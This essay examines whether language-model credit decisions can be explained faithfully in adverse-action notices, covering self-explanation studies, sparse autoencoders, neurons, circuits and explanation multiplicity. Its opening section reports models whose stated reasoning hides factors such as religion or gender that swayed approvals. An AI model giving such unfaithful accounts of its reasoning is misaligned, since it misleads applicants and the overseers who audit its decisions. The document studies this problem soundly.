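Five models approved women more often than men, by about 1.5 to 3 percentage points, without citing gender. Two approved formally worded applications 3 to 4 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it rejected one because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, a reason that would look normal in a notice, but approved the other despite the same ratio.

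These effects are small, so most decisions would have been the same without them. The AI-written edits may have changed more than the researchers intended, and all seven models date from 2025. Still, a lender could not have found the influence of religion by reading the rejected application and the model's reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) report a related problem in newer and larger models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They tested 15 open models on questions where the user's political or ethical preferences could sway the answer. Every model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow the preference less often when the model had to infer that preference from material such as emails than when it received a summary. The same was true when the information came through a software tool instead of the user's message.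 Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. The questions were not about credit, but a lending system that fetches bank statements and correspondence would receive much of its information in these ways.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, removed internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning. This lowered the probability of the model's answer. In their case studies, the written reasoning sometimes omitted concepts that mattered to the answer. The descriptions of those concepts were generated automatically and may be inaccurate.

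A model's description of how it generally uses a factor can also be wrong. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether each factor had a positive, negative or neutral effect on a prediction. On loan repayment, the answers matched the direction of the models' estimated Shapley values for 25 to 67 percent of the factors, compared with about a third for guessing.

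### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The best evidence in favour of models' own explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, on subjects such as income and heart disease, and measured

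Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The models' explanations achieved gains of 0.11 to 0.37, where 1 would mean that they removed every prediction error. They also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models did, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria that other models lack.

But a notice has to inform the person who receives it, so an average gain is not enough. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observer models made the wrong prediction after reading them. For the leading models, the rate was about 7 percent. If a similar rate held for credit denials, a lender that sent 100,000 notices a year would mislead about 7,000 people.

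*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, partly because the models are so sensitive that comparisons between similar inputs are unstable. A lender therefore has good reason not to rely on a single altered application to check a stated reason, but it still has to check, because the notice must be accurate.

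Tools that read a model's internal activity have not yet done better by this standard. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Giving the agent any of three such tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the concept targeted by the edit and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The study excluded methods that alter the internal activity and observe the result, so it provides little evidence about explanations based on such experiments.

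### Which choices the law settles

Interacting factors also make it harder to defend the second premise, that the grounds of an automated decision are facts about the model. In Shanklin and colleagues' notice example, all the relevant facts are known, yet at least two different notices are defensible. Somebody has to decide what counts as a principal reason before the facts can determine which reasons are principal.

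US law partly determines what makes a stated reason faithful. A reason must describe a factor the lender actually considered or scored, so a plausible reason is not enough, and a language model's statement about itself carries no special weight. The lender need not explain how the factor counted, so a test based on the model's scores seems to be enough for ordinary factors. The CFPB's examples permit comparing the applicant with a reference group near the cutoff but don't require it.

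The law does not settle whether a principal reason is one the denial depended on or one that would have been enough to cause it. The ban on leaving out a principal reason seems closer to comprehensiveness, since it concerns what would be missing from the notice, but a lender cannot apply it without first deciding which reasons are principal. The comments also give no rule for dividing an effect that two factors produce together, a problem that never arises on a scorecard. Shanklin and colleagues find no legal requirement to rank reasons by Shapley value and no legal objection to doing so.

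The comments also do not specify what error rate would be acceptable across many notices. When a lender records its choice of reference group, it could also record what it is claiming when it states a reason and how it treats joint effects. An examiner could then find a particular notice unfaithful by the lender's own standard, and separately ask whether that standard suits applicants who need to find errors in their files.

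## What internal features and circuits show about a decision

The faithfulness tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare change only the application. Checking whether an explanation describes the steps the model took to reach its output requires looking inside the model.

Imagine a lender whose language model reads a written application and answers "approve" or "deny". One applicant has two late card payments and uses 92 percent of the available credit, but has held the same job for eight years. The model answers "deny". To explain the denial mechanistically, the lender's analysts would record the model's internal activity, split it into parts they can name, trace how those parts affected one another and the answer, and then alter some of them to check the trace.

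### Recording the activity and splitting it up

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. The analysts can save these lists as the model processes the application. The last token's list is the most useful, because the model computes its answer from that list. Saving the lists requires direct access to the model, which lenders usually lack when they rent a commercial model over the internet.

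The recording is detailed, but nobody can read it. The analysts could compare many applications and show that files with late payments produce different activations from files without them. That would show that the information reached a certain layer, but not that the model used it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few internal features from a stock of many thousands. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe it with two equations:

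z = σ(xW + b)

x̂ = zW′ + b′

Here x is the list of activations, z says how strongly each internal feature is active, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The autoencoder learns W, W′, b and b′ in training, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Training commonly minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. For the imagined applicant, z might have 16,000 entries, of which 40 are above zero. Training does not specify that any feature should represent late payments, or any other concept, so at this stage the features have no names.

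The reconstruction is not exact, and the part it misses may matter. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace the original activations with the reconstruction and run the rest of the model on it. From the results they derive an upper limit on the original model's average prediction error. The limit is the sum of the altered model's error, the change in error that the reconstruction causes, and an allowance for new text that needs features outside a set collected beforehand. For three models the limit was informative, but only in the sense that it was lower than the error of a model that treats every token as equally likely.

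That is a low standard for a lender. It also concerns average error on ordinary text, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly leave aside whether individual features mean anything. An autoencoder could easily meet the standard and still lose the information that determined the outcome of one close decision.

### What a label establishes

Researchers usually name a feature by having another language model read the passages on which the feature is most active and suggest a description. Liu and Deng object that such a description covers when the feature is active but not how it affects the model. They use the model's weights to find which tokens each feature makes more likely. In two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, about a quarter of the features favoured a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust", though the exact share depends on cutoffs they chose.

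They then switched features off one at a time and compared pairs of equally large features, one with a coherent group and one without. In 88 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the layer, removing the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its main token more than removing the other did. The labels for features with coherent groups therefore have experimental support. The other features may do something else, such as directing the model's attention from one part of the text to another, which a word or two may not describe at all.

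Labels for broad concepts are less reliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that a standard method would pick out as representing reasoning because they are much more active on worked solutions than on ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the top 100 features and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded at least weakly, and in the main results, 23 to 66 percent responded strongly.

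For 248 of the features that did not respond, a language model tried to write text that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and to reword real reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None passed. The test was strict, since the same model wrote the counterexamples and judged the results, and it had up to ten rounds for each feature. Ma and colleagues also do not rule out that reasoning is spread over many features, or that a feature mixes a verbal cue with something deeper.

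They offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. An autoencoder trained to use few features can easily represent a cue that recurs in the same form, but it needs many features to represent everything that varies around that cue. Financial distress might show up in an application as a lost job, a medical bill or a loan from a relative, while the word "overdue" looks the same every time. A feature that analysts label "financial distress" could therefore be a detector for that word. They could test the label by adding a sentence about an overdue library book, and by describing the applicant's troubles without the usual vocabulary. If the label fails, a notice based on it would misstate the reason for the denial, even though the feature did contribute to it.

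### Reading neurons instead

Analysts could also read the model's own neurons instead of using the autoencoder. The relevant neurons each add one fixed pattern to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Researchers had largely given up on reading neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

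Several publications in 2026 argue that this was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits can be traced using as few neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. On questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate step of identifying the state.

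Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that about 90 percent of neurons have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

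Much of the change comes from looking at what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", a word missing from the neuron's automated description. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

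Neurons have an advantage for a lender because they are parts of the model that made the decision and involve no reconstruction. But an explanation made of readable parts can still be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their prediction error within 2.9 percent of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a denial works the same way, its explanation could list thousands of individually clear neurons.

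Readable neurons may still be imprecise. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for detecting harmful text, and these neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out, it is unknown whether the Goodfire results hold for commercial models whose designs are secret. A lender might well want to use such a model.

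### Tracing the denial

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. Anthropic (2025) described a method in two stages, which first identifies the features and then works out the circuits that connect them. The result for one input is an attribution graph. Its points are the tokens of the application, the active features and the possible answers, and its arrows carry estimates of direct influence:

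contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight of the direct path from A to B

Suppose that for this applicant, the model's score for "deny" exceeds its score for "approve" by 0.8. An invented graph might divide this margin as follows.

| Source | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Financial distress (activation 4 × weight 0.5) | +2.0 |
| Steady employment | −0.6 |
| Model's general lean towards "approve" | −1.0 |
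| Unexplained remainder | +0.4 |
| Total | +0.8 |

One step further back in the graph, the late payments might account for 3 of the 4 units of financial distress and the heavy credit use for the other 1. An input attribution could have ranked late payments first too. The graph also shows that both problems affected the answer through financial distress, which is a reason to group them, and that steady employment counted in the applicant's favour but not enough to outweigh them.

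The remainder in this example is half the size of the margin, so the named features alone do not determine the decision. Graphs of this kind also take the model's attention as given, so they show that information about late payments reached the last token, but not why the model attended more to it than to the eight years in one job. The calculation uses a simplified version of the model, in which readable features replace some of the original parts. A second team might also draw a different graph.

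We probably won't have complete accounts of how large models work soon. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them, but that its priorities shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could be useful for AI safety sooner. Lindsey attributes the shift mostly to urgency rather than to the failure of the older programme. In some of the new work, researchers are studying why a model took a particular action, which is close to what a rejected applicant would want to know.

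Because the graph is only an estimate, the analysts have to test it on the real model, which they could do by setting financial distress to zero and rerunning the application. The graph predicts a margin of −1.2, which means approval. If the real margin falls to about −1.2, the trace has passed a serious test. If it falls only to 0.5, either the trace was wrong or other parts of the model compensated for the missing feature. Zero may be an unrealistic level, since even approved applicants probably show some sign of distress. At a more typical level of 2, the graph predicts a margin of −0.2, which is still an approval.

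### Steering a feature and using it

Analysts can reverse a decision by altering a feature that played no part in it. If the distress feature ranges from 0 to 6 in real applications, for example, setting it to 60 could trigger later computations that no application would. A resulting denial would show that changing the feature can control the answer, which researchers call steering, but not that the feature contributed to the original denial.

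Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate the two by altering features only to values that occur on natural inputs. In credit terms, let c₁ be an application with late payments and c₀ a similar one without them, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on each. Y(c, z) is how often the model denies application c when the analysts set the feature to z. Averaged over many such pairs,

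Installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

Removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Δ is the natural difference in denials between the two files. Installation gives the clean file the other file's level of distress and measures how much of Δ appears. Removal gives the other file the clean file's level and measures how much of Δ disappears. Rescue disturbs the model at an earlier stage, restores the feature to its natural value, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns.

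Che and Li's main case was a feature in a Gemma model that earlier researchers had linked to unfamiliar names and titles. Strongly steering this feature made the model decline to answer 79 percent of questions about unfamiliar things, up from 33 percent. Che and Li then set the feature to a value near the top of its natural range at a single token, which raised the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, not distinguishable from no effect. Setting it at the same token to the much higher value that steering reaches raised the share by 12 points.

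They also ran the installation and removal tests on other candidates. The two "directions" in the table are average differences between a model's activations for familiar and unfamiliar things, so they don't depend on an autoencoder.

| Candidate | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
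| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single feature for unfamiliar things, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |

The first row shows that a claim about use can succeed. The 147 features reproduced almost all of the difference between singular and plural, and removing their values eliminated almost all of it. But this is a simple grammar rule in a very small model. Even there, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56 when Che and Li wrote the same feature values into the model by a different method.

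The Llama result is harder to interpret because installing the direction was nearly enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it made hardly any difference. One explanation is that other parts of the model carry the same information, so the small effect of removing the direction does not prove that the model didn't use it. In a separate check, removing a direction at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45.

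Installation tests whether a stated reason would have been enough for the denial, and removal tests whether the denial depended on it. Looking inside the model does not settle which of these a principal reason has to satisfy. It does seem to exclude a weaker reading, on which a factor counts because exaggerating it through strong steering would have changed the answer. Regulation B's comments require factors the lender "actually considered", and such a change is no evidence of that. Che and Li's figures are averages over many inputs, but a notice concerns one applicant, so the analysts would have to run removal on that applicant's file.

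### What a notice could say about the mortgage model

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment closely resembles the imagined lender's situation. Their paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank of England's views. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Gemma-3 approved 27.13 percent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27 percent of those with White-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10.

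Tripathy and Buckmann then calculated the average difference between the two groups' activations at the last token. The difference grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last. But it was about 1 percent of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and near its peak, so the activations as a whole must have grown at a similar rate.

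To test whether this signal could affect decisions, they took 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added the average difference, multiplied by 5 to 40, to the activations. At a multiplier of 40, edits in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. The same edits in early or late layers had little effect, and edits in either direction rarely turned denials into approvals. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, decisions on applications with Black-associated names flipped most easily, so the asymmetry differs between models.

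They also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where a multiplier of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late signal is meaningful rather than accumulated noise. But the difference from layer 46 is much larger, so multiplying it by ten makes a very strong push at layer 24. As a control, they repeated the steering with differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. Those differences were also much smaller, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. The control would be more convincing if the pushes had been equally strong.

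By Che and Li's standard, this is evidence of control, not use. At layer 24, a multiplier of 40 makes the added pattern roughly 40 percent as large as the activations. The signal's natural size corresponds to a multiplier of 1, which the original pairs already tested, because swapping one name for the other gives every layer the activations that go with the other name. The answer stayed the same in 1,478 of the 1,500 pairs. Tripathy and Buckmann reasonably worry that somebody could exploit the hidden signal, but that concerns security and future changes to the model, not why it denied these applications.

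So for nearly all the denials, a notice could truthfully leave out the name. It could cite a low credit score, for example, if the lender had checked that a higher score would have changed the decision for that applicant. The approval rate rose with the credit score.

In 12 of the 22 exceptional pairs, the model denied an applicant with a Black-associated name and would have approved the same file under the White-associated name. If a principal reason is one the denial depended on, the name was a principal reason in those cases, and a notice that cited only the credit score would be incomplete. The other 10 pairs went the other way, so there is no sign of a racial pattern, and another name from the same group might also have changed such close decisions. But the lack of a pattern would not help the 12 applicants. A lender that discovered this would do better to reconsider the application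 than to list the name as a reason. It could discover this by swapping the names, without looking inside the model.

A lender that relied only on labelled features would have missed the signal about race. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers with autoencoders of about 16,000 features each, and the features that varied most with the name had no recognisable connection to race. They suggest that the signal is spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it. Either way, failing to find a feature labelled "race" is weak evidence that a model has no information about race.

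### A scorecard made of named concepts

These difficulties all arise from trying to explain a decision after a language model has made it. A lender could avoid many of them by using the language model only to read the application and a simple formula to make the decision. In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) built a predictor of this kind for clinical trials. It uses a trial's registered plan to predict outcomes such as whether the trial will be completed or stop early.

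Shen started with the 65,536 features of an autoencoder for one layer of Llama 3.1 and used a language model to name 11,082 of them. A second language model then tried to pick out the passages on which each feature was active, from its name alone. About 16 percent of the names (1,772) passed this test. Shen kept those as concepts and fitted a logistic regression to 6,000 past trials. The result works like a scorecard in which each factor records only whether a concept appears anywhere in the document. The formula for trial completion uses 162 concepts.

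In a credit version with invented weights, the formula might start from −0.5, and an application might contain three concepts: a recent missed payment (+1.1), an unexplained gap in employment (+0.4) and a long-standing job (−0.7). The log-odds of default are then 0.3, a probability of about 57 percent. The missed payment triples the odds, and the long-standing job halves them. These terms account for the whole score, and steering is unnecessary, because the formula is the whole decision. The lender can also quote the passage where each concept's feature was most active, so the applicant can see whether the model misread something.

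Shen tested the explanations by deleting the passages they cited. On trial completion, this changed the prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages of the same length. For two language models that had explained their own predictions, the figures were 1.4 and 1.2. When the task was to estimate the number of participants, all three did about equally well. The predictor always quoted the document word for word, but 16 to 19 percent of the language models' quotations could not be found in it.

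This case best supports the premise that mechanistic methods can reliably identify the grounds of a decision, but it does so by design. The formula replaces Llama's judgement of the trial with one whose grounds are visible, so it does not explain how Llama would have judged the trial. Shen mainly passes the concepts as evidence to a larger language model, which gives the final answer. That made the larger model more accurate, but the exact explanation covers only the evidence, not what the larger model did with it. A lender that wanted exact explanations in its notices would have to let the formula make the decision.

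The formula is less accurate than a version that uses the strength of each feature instead of only its presence. Averaged over five tasks, the formula scored about 69 and the other version 73, on a scale where 50 is guessing. Shen considers the other version's predictions impossible to explain. For ordinary tables of credit data, a conventional scorecard would be simpler. The method makes more sense for written material, such as an applicant's account of a bad year or a small firm's business plan.

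Some familiar problems would remain. A name that passed the test can still be slightly wrong, and Shen checked the names only on passages about who may join a trial. The results also come from one autoencoder at one layer of one model. The weights record associations, which may be odd. In one of Shen's examples, a requirement that doctors confirm cancer by examining tissue counts towards a prediction that a trial will stop early. A lender using such a formula might find that mentioning a second job counts against an applicant, and the notice would have to say so, much as it has to cite the age of a car.

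## Whether two analysts would find the same mechanism

Anyone who adds up the weights in Shen's formula gets the same explanation. Explaining a model that a lender already uses takes more judgement, because the analyst has to choose which internal parts to alter, what to replace them with and how large an effect must be to count. Suppose two analysts study the same denial with the same software but choose different, equally defensible settings. One might trace the denial to late payments and the other to a gap in employment.

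The lender could then print whichever reason suited it. An examiner who repeated the analysis and got a different answer couldn't tell whether the lender had made a mistake or just used different settings. The rule that reasons must be accurate would still apply, but violations would be very hard to prove. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, raise a similar worry about methods that explain a model after training, because people mostly ask for explanations when their interests conflict with the provider's.

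### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had to output yes if exactly one of its two inputs was on. A lender might use such a rule to flag applications in which only one of two credit bureaus reports a bankruptcy.

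The researchers listed every circuit in this network and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. The researchers then looked for a simple logical operation that each neuron in a circuit could be performing, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

A network could compute even a rule this simple through different steps. It could check whether at least one bureau reports a bankruptcy and whether both do, and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the first bureau reports one and whether only the second does, and answer yes if either is true.

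Experiments on the network's internal activity did not settle which account was right. The researchers took two candidate procedures, searched for places in the network where changing the activity had exactly the effect each procedure predicted, and found perfect matches for both. In other networks, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks.

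This might not matter for a denial notice. Any circuit that computes the bankruptcy rule has to use both bureaus' reports, so the notice would cite the bankruptcy record no matter which of the 85 circuits the analyst found. The lender would have a problem only if different circuits led it to cite different factors.

More than one circuit can also explain the same behaviour in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 on a standard test in which the model reads text such as "Anna and Tom went to the bank, and Tom gave a form to" and should prefer "Anna" to "Tom" as the next word. They found two circuits that each did the task perfectly when run alone. One had 1,158 connections and the other had 1,289, but they shared only 96. Removing either circuit from the full model cut its accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing, so each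 looked both sufficient and necessary.

Chen and colleagues set their search to avoid connections it had already used. Two analysts working without that restriction would presumably find mechanisms that overlap more. But a lender that disliked its first explanation could run the same kind of search to find another.

### Explanations of close decisions

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested groups of neurons in three small pre-trained language models, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had when the model was asked only for the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in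 28 of 32 cases, while altering 12 random neurons never did.

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in the right answer was low, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results, and the low- and high-confidence cases contained different questions, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

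If a language model answers "approve" or "deny", the two answers have almost equal scores for an applicant near the cutoff. If Yavuz's pattern holds for credit, mechanistic explanations would be least definite for these applicants. A correct reason would also help these applicants most, because fixing a small error in their file could reverse the decision.

Some of this ambiguity comes from arithmetic and would affect any method. On the scorecard with a cutoff of 145, an applicant who scored 140 could have gained the missing five points from any of several factors, but the card still shows what each factor earned. An analyst who stops at the first group of neurons that reverses the decision may never learn that another group would also reverse it. A lender should therefore look for other such groups, and check whether they trace back to the same factors, before treating one group as the reason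 for a close denial.

A separate experiment shows that an explanation can depend on one setting, the value used to replace a neuron's activity. Yavuz asked an even smaller model about capital cities and set 12 neurons to zero, which reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent. Replacing the same neurons' activity with their values from other capital-city questions had almost no effect. The model relies on these neurons, but they are about equally active whatever the question, so they do not seem to carry information about a particular city. An analyst who used zeros would probably include them in the explanation, while one who used values from other questions would leave them out.

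### 15,840 ways to analyse one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often such choices change what an analyst would report. The experiment, from August, used the smallest version of GPT-2 and the same name-completion task as Chen and colleagues. Mahale varied seven settings, taking every option from published work:

- the rule for scoring connections
- the method of disabling a connection
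- the altered text that supplies replacement activity
- the measure of how well a circuit performs
- the threshold for accepting a circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the sample of prompts

Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance, with 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring rules crashed on this task, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a claim about how the model does the task.

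A fixed program that used no language model turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The version for technical documentation gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed). A second version for the person affected, based on the right to an explanation in Article 86, began with the part of the input that mattered most.

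The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random yield different statements. Suppose that half of a large set of analyses yield one statement, 30 percent yield a second and 20 percent a third. The chance that two of them agree is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the flip rate is 62 percent. Mahale's formula is

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that yield a particular statement, and the sum runs over all the statements. Subtracting 1 keeps an analysis from being paired with itself.

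| Statement | Versions that occurred | Share of the commonest version | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, location and size | 9 | 41.1% | 73.2% |
| Technical file, location only | 3 | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| Affected person, most detailed | 8 | 47.9% | 67.4% |
| Affected person, coarsest | 2 | 72.9% | 39.5% |

The most common technical statement placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5 percent, placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers. A regulator who received both would have two contradictory descriptions of the same model.

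The most influential setting was the measure of how well a circuit performs. When Mahale compared only analyses that used the same measure, the flip rate for the full technical statement fell from 73.2 to 59.4 percent. Comparing only analyses that used the same sample of prompts made almost no difference. Two of the four measures were sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which also gave conflicting results for lists of reasons in Shanklin and colleagues' examples. A lender could therefore base its choice of measure on whether it takes a principal reason to be one the denial depended on or one that would have been enough to cause it. It would still have to choose the other six settings.

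Mahale proposes a criterion for filing such evidence. A company would list the settings a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and run the analysis under all of them. It would file a statement only if enough of the results agreed. Mahale sets the threshold at 95, 90 or 80 percent, depending on how much disagreement the regulator would tolerate. No statement in the experiment reached 80 percent.

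This criterion is attractive because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. But the company draws up the list of settings and could leave out those that give awkward results. It could also make its statement so vague that it would pass every time, such as "The model used the information in the application." The criterion therefore works only alongside a separate requirement to be specific, which US credit law already has.

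### How much the disagreement matters

The experiment covers one small, old model and one sentence-completion task. Mahale has planned but not yet run a replication on a second small model. Some evidence suggests that consistent circuits are no easier to find in larger models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the data from which they derived circuits, and found that the circuits varied more in Llama models with about a billion parameters than in small GPT-2. They add that this instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid, since some of it may be noise that more data or better methods would remove.

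Mahale's method detects something about the model. Among circuits of equal size, technical statements differed in 27.5 percent of pairs, compared with 42.3 percent for random sets of connections. A lender would still need more than this improvement on chance.

A more serious objection is that circuits that look different can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits varied with how common the words were, and even between repeated runs on equally common words. Yet connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. On this view, Mahale may have counted different descriptions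 of one mechanism.

Mahale replies that the circuits behaved differently. Two circuits agreed on which examples they got right or wrong only 60 percent of the time, hardly more than chance given their accuracy. This is less convincing than it sounds, because accuracy ranged from 51 percent for some circuit sizes to 95 percent for others. If the test is choosing the right one of two names, 51 percent is close to guessing. Two circuits with accuracy that low will often disagree, and neither explains the model. Where accuracy was high, agreement reached 92 percent.

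A careful analyst would probably not file a circuit that is right half the time, so the 73.2 percent may overstate the disagreement among analyses that anyone would rely on. The largest circuits all yielded the same technical statement, but random sets of that many connections also yielded only one statement, because sets that large touch nearly every part of the model. Circuits that perform equally well can also differ. In one comparison by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, two circuits for a task about years each departed from the full model's answers in about 20 percent of cases, but fewer than 9 percent of the connections in either circuit were in both.

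Of Mahale's figures, the 39.5 percent flip rate for the statement to the affected person is the most relevant to consumer credit. That statement is the closest to an adverse action notice, which must name the inputs that counted but never mentions layers. The rate is also high for a statement with only two versions, since the maximum is about 50 percent.

### Input attributions vary too

Other explanation methods can be unstable too. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which works with financial supervisors, lists instability among the known limits of techniques such as Shapley values and notes that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, changing the reference applicants changed the leading reason for 32 percent of rejected applicants. That figure can't be compared directly with Mahale's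 39.5 percent, because Sudjianto and Burakov changed one setting and Mahale changed seven. If a lender also varied how it grouped inputs and which version of Shapley values it used, even more of its notices might change.

The two kinds of method differ more in what their settings mean. Choosing a reference applicant means deciding whom the lender should compare the applicant with, which regulators and courts can debate. Once the lender has chosen the reference applicant, the grouping of inputs and the scale for the output, baseline Shapley values follow exactly from the model's outputs. Circuit discovery requires choices with no obvious counterpart in law. For example, the purposes of a denial notice give no reason to replace a disabled connection's signal with zero rather than an average.

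Some mechanistic results are almost as definite as a Shapley value. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard explain that, for one input and one comparison input, an analyst can calculate exactly how much a given connection affects the output. Most of the variation arises when analysts generalise from many inputs, use fast approximations and decide which connections to keep. So if two analysts take the same internal feature for financial distress and set it to its level in the same approved application, they should get the same change in the applicant's result.

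The third premise, that mechanistic methods can reliably identify the grounds of a decision, is therefore stronger when an analyst claims that "lowering this feature to that level reverses this denial" than when the analyst claims to have found the circuit behind the denial. The narrower claim still depends on someone's choice of comparison, but so does every list of reasons from a scorecard.

### The case for prescribed settings

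A regulator could remove much of the disagreement by prescribing the settings. Credit law already does this in part for scorecards, since the CFPB's comments describe two methods of selecting reasons and accept others that produce similar results. If all seven of Mahale's settings were fixed, two analysts would get the same circuit, an examiner could reproduce it, and a lender could not vary the settings to get a circuit it preferred.

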